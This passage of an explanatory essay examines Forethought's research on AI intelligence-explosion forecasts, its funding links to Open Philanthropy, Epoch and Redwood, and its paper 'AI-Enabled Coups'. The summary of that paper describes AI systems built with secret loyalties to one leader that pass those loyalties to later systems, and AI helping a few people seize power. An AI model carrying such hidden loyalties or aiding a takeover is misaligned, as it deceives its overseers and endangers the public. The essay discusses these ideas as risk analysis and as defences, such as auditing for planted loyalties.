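The threshold is r = 1. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. When r is exactly 1, that extra research produces the next doubling in the same time as the last one. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner, and progress accelerates until it approaches the limits of software. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows.

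The estimate of r that Serhat criticised on Manifund, 0.8 to 2.4, spans this threshold. In the simplest version of the model, where twice as many researchers get twice as much done, an r of 0.8 makes each doubling take about 19% longer than the last. With an r of 2.4, each takes about a third less time, and all the later doublings together would take about twice as long as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that a feedback loop would accelerate progress at roughly even, and a range this wide doesn't support much more confidence than that.

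Thorstad's point about ideas does not settle the matter, because ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r was roughly 5. However, chips are a different technology from AI software, and chipmakers were also spending more and more on equipment.

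Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Eth and Davidson consider two: training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires a lot of computing power. They think workarounds could still allow a runaway loop, but other researchers dispute whether computing power would hold it back. Also, r does not directly measure what Thorstad doubts. A system that runs twice as efficiently is not twice as intelligent, so even a high r would leave open how much ability each doubling of efficiency adds.

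The data behind r are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence, and calls the data and models in earlier empirical work flawed. AI companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers rather than the chips. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. It relies heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues that Eth and Davidson used, so it adds little independent evidence about r.

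MacAskill and Moorhouse list no work by Thorstad in their references, but much of Forethought's agenda could survive even if he is right about self-improvement, because their conservative scenario doesn't depend on the feedback loop. That scenario still requires computing power and algorithms to keep improving for a decade, and AI labour to substitute well for human researchers.

### What GPI did that Forethought mostly does not

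Thorstad's paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a peer-reviewed journal. Much of GPI's work was similar, producing technical results that did not depend on any forecast about AI. In decision theory, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unappealing features. Some theories require giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minuscule chance of something enormous. Some require passing up an enormous gain to avoid a minuscule extra risk. Any theory that does neither must allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Longtermists need an answer to this result because they often argue by multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers of future lives. GPI's economists studied questions such as how economic growth affects existential risk. Forethought borrows growth models from economics,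 but mainly to forecast AI progress.

Forethought does publish some population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill addresses what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If every additional life worth living makes the world better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory that avoids this conclusion without implying something just as bad. MacAskill thinks he may have found one, in work with Christian Tarsney, a former GPI researcher, and he calls it probably the best idea he has ever had. *The Saturation View* is a quick first draft, which the two plan to turn into a joint paper.

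## How is Forethought tied to Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI and Redwood Research?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of both FHI and GPI. Epoch AI is a research group that gathers data on AI and forecasts its progress, and Redwood Research is a technical AI safety group. Forethought lists Open Philanthropy and Redwood among the places where its outside collaborators work. It does not list Epoch, but Davidson sits on Epoch's board and some of Forethought's forecasts depend on Epoch's data.

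### People from Open Philanthropy

Davidson was a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page also lists earlier jobs at a start-up and at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

His reports on how soon and how fast AI might advance addressed questions also central to the Worldview Investigations team, which, like FHI, was a model for Forethought. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in early 2019, as it was setting up the team, and later led it. Carlsmith recalls a summary of the hypotheses they were testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted to explain its reasoning clearly enough that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it and either agree or point out the mistake. They had in mind the charity evaluator GiveWell's public write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets.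 They knew few people would read their work so closely, but thought that making it possible to check would keep their own thinking honest.

Forethought took over the questions, but the team had a grantmaker waiting for its answers, whereas Forethought has to persuade other organisations to act.

Carlsmith left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* page, he works there on Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave. Forethought has moved towards the same subject. Davidson and MacAskill published two pieces on the character of AI systems in March 2026, and by then Forethought had advised some companies, which it doesn't name, on documents of this kind.

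### Endorsement without Good Ventures' money

Coefficient Giving assesses where donations would do the most good. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but it also advises other donors. It can therefore recommend groups that Good Ventures declines to fund, as it did with Forethought. Forethought says that Coefficient Giving checked with Good Ventures, and that Forethought did not fit the foundation's preferences at the time. Forethought says it cannot speak to the foundation's reasons.

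Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who distributes a grant budget through Manifund, described the same arrangement in a note on Forethought's page there. He wrote that Open Philanthropy endorsed Forethought but could not give to it directly, "for various reasons that I don't think are particularly important", which he doesn't list either.

Forethought started with money from two wealthy donors. In late 2025 it reported raising $5.2m over 12 months from private donors and institutions. Its budget for 2026 was $4.1m, or $5.1m if it could expand. Either budget comes to about $320,000 per full-time post, including programmes and overheads. It asked for another $2.4m to sustain the smaller budget until June 2027, or $3.9m to sustain the larger one.

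FHI and GPI, by contrast, got money directly from Open Philanthropy. So did the Forethought Foundation, through a recommended grant of £278,488 (about $349,000). The new Forethought is less exposed to one funder's change of mind, but it has to find private donors who like unusual research and can afford to fund it. Forethought says the donors it has found don't give enough to easily fill the gap.

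Coefficient Giving's opinion still influences funding. Nanda invited Forethought to apply for his grant, though he said he had not engaged much with its work. He relied on people he respected and on favorable reports from Open Philanthropy and from Longview Philanthropy, which was also recommending Forethought to donors.

### Epoch's board, software and data

Davidson's connection with Epoch goes back at least to 2023, when Open Philanthropy released his report on how fast AI might take off. The report models the period from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when AI could do all of them. In the abstract on Open Philanthropy's site, Davidson's best guess was that AI at the end of this period would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as AI at the start. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the quality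 of the algorithms.

The model then simulates how long it would take to get there as spending on chips rises, hardware and algorithms improve, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the main result as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year to cover a 10,000-fold gap in three years.

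Epoch's staff programmed the model and ran the simulations, including one analysis with 10,000 samples of the uncertain inputs. They also built a website where readers can change the assumptions and see how the forecast changes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website.

Davidson writes on his website that he is on Epoch's board. The latest available confirmation is from April 2026, when Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed him and Ajeya Cotra in a group between the staff and the advisers. Davidson's 2023 model builds on Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, an earlier forecast of AI timelines.

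Forethought also uses Epoch's numbers. *AI-Enabled Coups*, for example, estimates how many AI systems a company could run in 2030. It takes Epoch's projection that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second, and divides it by Carlsmith's estimate, from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. Both inputs come from organisations closely connected to Forethought, and the brain estimate alone makes the answer uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

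### Whether computing power would stop an explosion

Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have also made what Davidson considers the best objection to a software intelligence explosion (one that needs no extra chips). They put it forward in early 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch had earlier estimated that such an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were all that mattered. Erdil and Barnett thought effort was probably not all that mattered, because researchers learn from experiments, which need computing power.

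If research effort and experiments complement each other, a growing number of AI researchers will eventually have too few chips for their experiments. How soon this happens depends on how well one can replace the other. Nobody had a good estimate of this for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett used one for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They concluded that the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. They admitted that the evidence was poor and called an explosion unlikely by default.

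Davidson answered in April 2025 with Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He put the objection into a standard economic formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour done by AI, and α sets the relative weights of K and L. ρ measures how well labour can replace computing power. Suppose Y, K and L all start at 1, α is one half, and only labour grows. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and progress can never go faster than 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting speed.

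| ρ | Fastest possible progress, with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's speed |
| −0.4 (roughly Epoch's manufacturing figure) | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Most economic estimates of ρ are low enough that they seem to rule out an explosion, but Davidson thinks they are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. They measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster. More efficient algorithms would let a company run more experiments on the same chips. And a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments, so the best route matters more than the average one.

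He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so computing power would hold back only the later stages. This estimate rests heavily on his view, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, that a limit of 10 times today's speed is implausible and that even 30 times seems too low. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, thought both sides were misusing the formula. In a world with today's computers but only one, very slow, AI researcher, the formula would cap progress at a small multiple of that person's speed, however many geniuses joined in. The limit depends on which starting point the modeller picks, and the commenter saw no reason to think labour and computing power are in balance today.

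The most useful outside test is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Whitfill and Wu used data from AI companies and cited Davidson's post as a summary of the debate. In their analysis, labour can substitute for computing power if small experiments are good enough, but if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the two are strong complements and an explosion stalls.

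Davidson had anticipated the second possibility. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho offers another explanation. Some innovations save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, a modern language-model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale and 26 times as efficient when the training run was 30 times larger. Some apparent software progress may therefore have come from bigger training runs, which could not keep getting bigger if the supply of chips stopped growing. Ho cautions that the experiments were tiny by the standards of commercial AI, and that better data may explain much of the progress instead.

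Davidson disagrees with Ho and Whitfill even when ρ is 0, the case with no hard limit. Davidson thinks the returns to research effort are then comfortably high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that growth in labour alone would still lose about two thirds of its effect, because computing power accounts for that share of the research input. This would cut their estimates of r, the returns parameter, to a third of their value, putting all of them below the threshold of 1.

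Despite this, the two sides' forecasts overlap. Davidson defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without more hardware, and gives it a 10–40% chance. Ho gives about 15% to 100,000-fold software progress in a year. Davidson found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Epoch's conclusion. He may disagree more with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they expected explosive economic growth but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. Forethought's contrary conclusion draws partly on Besiroglu's own work, since he led the 2024 estimates used in Davidson's papers with Eth and Houlden.

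### *AI-Enabled Coups* and Redwood

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Lukas Finnveden now works at Redwood, but according to the acknowledgements, he and Davidson did most of the research while they worked at Open Philanthropy. This links one of Forethought's main papers to Open Philanthropy, even though Good Ventures declined to fund Forethought.

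The paper describes three risk factors. The first is the replacement of soldiers and officials by AI systems that obey a single leader. Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project could have its systems built to serve him covertly, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they helped design. The third is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, weapons research or hacking.

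Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set rules against helping with coups, check their systems for hidden loyalties, protect them against tampering by the developers' own senior executives, and share powerful systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee the leading projects, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a leader who was seizing power could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that some would be hard for one person to remove and that strong protections might deter an attempt.

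Serhat, the reader who criticised Forethought's evidence on Manifund, asked how likely these threats were relative to each other and how anyone would test whether the safeguards worked. The paper has no good answer to the first question, since it makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power and argues only that the danger is serious enough to guard against. The second question is easier to answer, because outsiders can plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system and see whether auditors find it. Forethought's plans for 2026 included supporting technical research on detecting such loyalties.

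Finnveden's career shows how closely these organisations are linked. According to Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden* page, he was a research scholar at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy. He still listed Open Philanthropy as his employer in May 2025, a month after the paper appeared, but by August he listed Redwood. He is also a research affiliate of Forethought, whose site carries his essays from as early as October 2022, well before the present organisation began.

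At Open Philanthropy, he wrote about making deals with misaligned AI. He later discussed the idea as a Redwood analyst on Forethought's podcast, in *Why make deals with misaligned AIs*. Forethought also listed it among its research topics for 2026.

The other documented link to Redwood is Ryan Greenblatt, whom Forethought names as a collaborator. Davidson tentatively credits him with an example in the reply to Epoch, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers could in principle do an experiment's calculations in their heads, so labour could fully replace computing power. Davidson says this would never be practical. The contribution is small, and Davidson's publication list includes no paper with Greenblatt. There is no known grant between Forethought and Redwood.

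### How often Davidson writes with outsiders

Forethought's page for Davidson listed 20 pieces up to October 2026. He wrote eight alone, eight with colleagues at Forethought, and four with people who appear not to have been on its staff:

| Date | Piece | Outside co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Interviews with AI researchers about faster AI progress | Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic |
| March 2025 | *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* | Daniel Eth |
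| April 2025 | *AI-Enabled Coups* | Lukas Finnveden |
| August 2025 | *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | Tom Houlden |

Outsiders therefore worked on a third of his co-authored pieces, and on none since August 2025. But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill published four short pieces on closely related questions on the same day in March 2025, and counting those as one would raise the share from four in twelve to four in nine.

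Finnveden is the only outside co-author whose employer at the time is confirmed. The other four are not on Forethought's current staff list, which is only weak evidence that they were outside Forethought in 2025, and their affiliations are unknown. The list therefore has one paper with a co-author confirmed to have been at Open Philanthropy when it appeared, and none with a co-author confirmed to have been at Epoch or Redwood. Counting co-authored papers also misses most of Forethought's relationship with Epoch, which consists of data, software and a board seat.

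### Endorsements and outside criticism

The same few people have several roles. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote most of one section of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's post about the 2023 model. He also advises Epoch, commented on *AI-Enabled Coups* before publication, and gave a testimonial for Forethought's fundraising. Carlsmith reviewed *AI-Enabled Coups*, provided one of its key numbers, and called Forethought the best institution in the world for its kind of macrostrategy. When Ho compiled estimates of software progress for Epoch, he included a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues.

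None of this is improper, and in a field this small the people best able to judge a paper often know its authors. But the endorsements are not independent. A donor who hears praise from Coefficient Giving, Longview, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith is hearing from four sources that may share assumptions and may have influenced one another. Some of Forethought's evidence of impact has the same weakness. For example, it reports that it was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded.

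People inside the network have made substantive criticisms. Epoch published Erdil and Barnett's case against an explosion while Forethought was publishing the case that one might happen, and Ho has criticised both his own earlier estimates and Davidson's use of them. Forethought has had less help from people outside the network. One outsider, Erica De Bruin, was among the dozens of reviewers of *AI-Enabled Coups*, which cites her book on how states prevent coups. Her comments are not public, and the paper appeared on Forethought's website.
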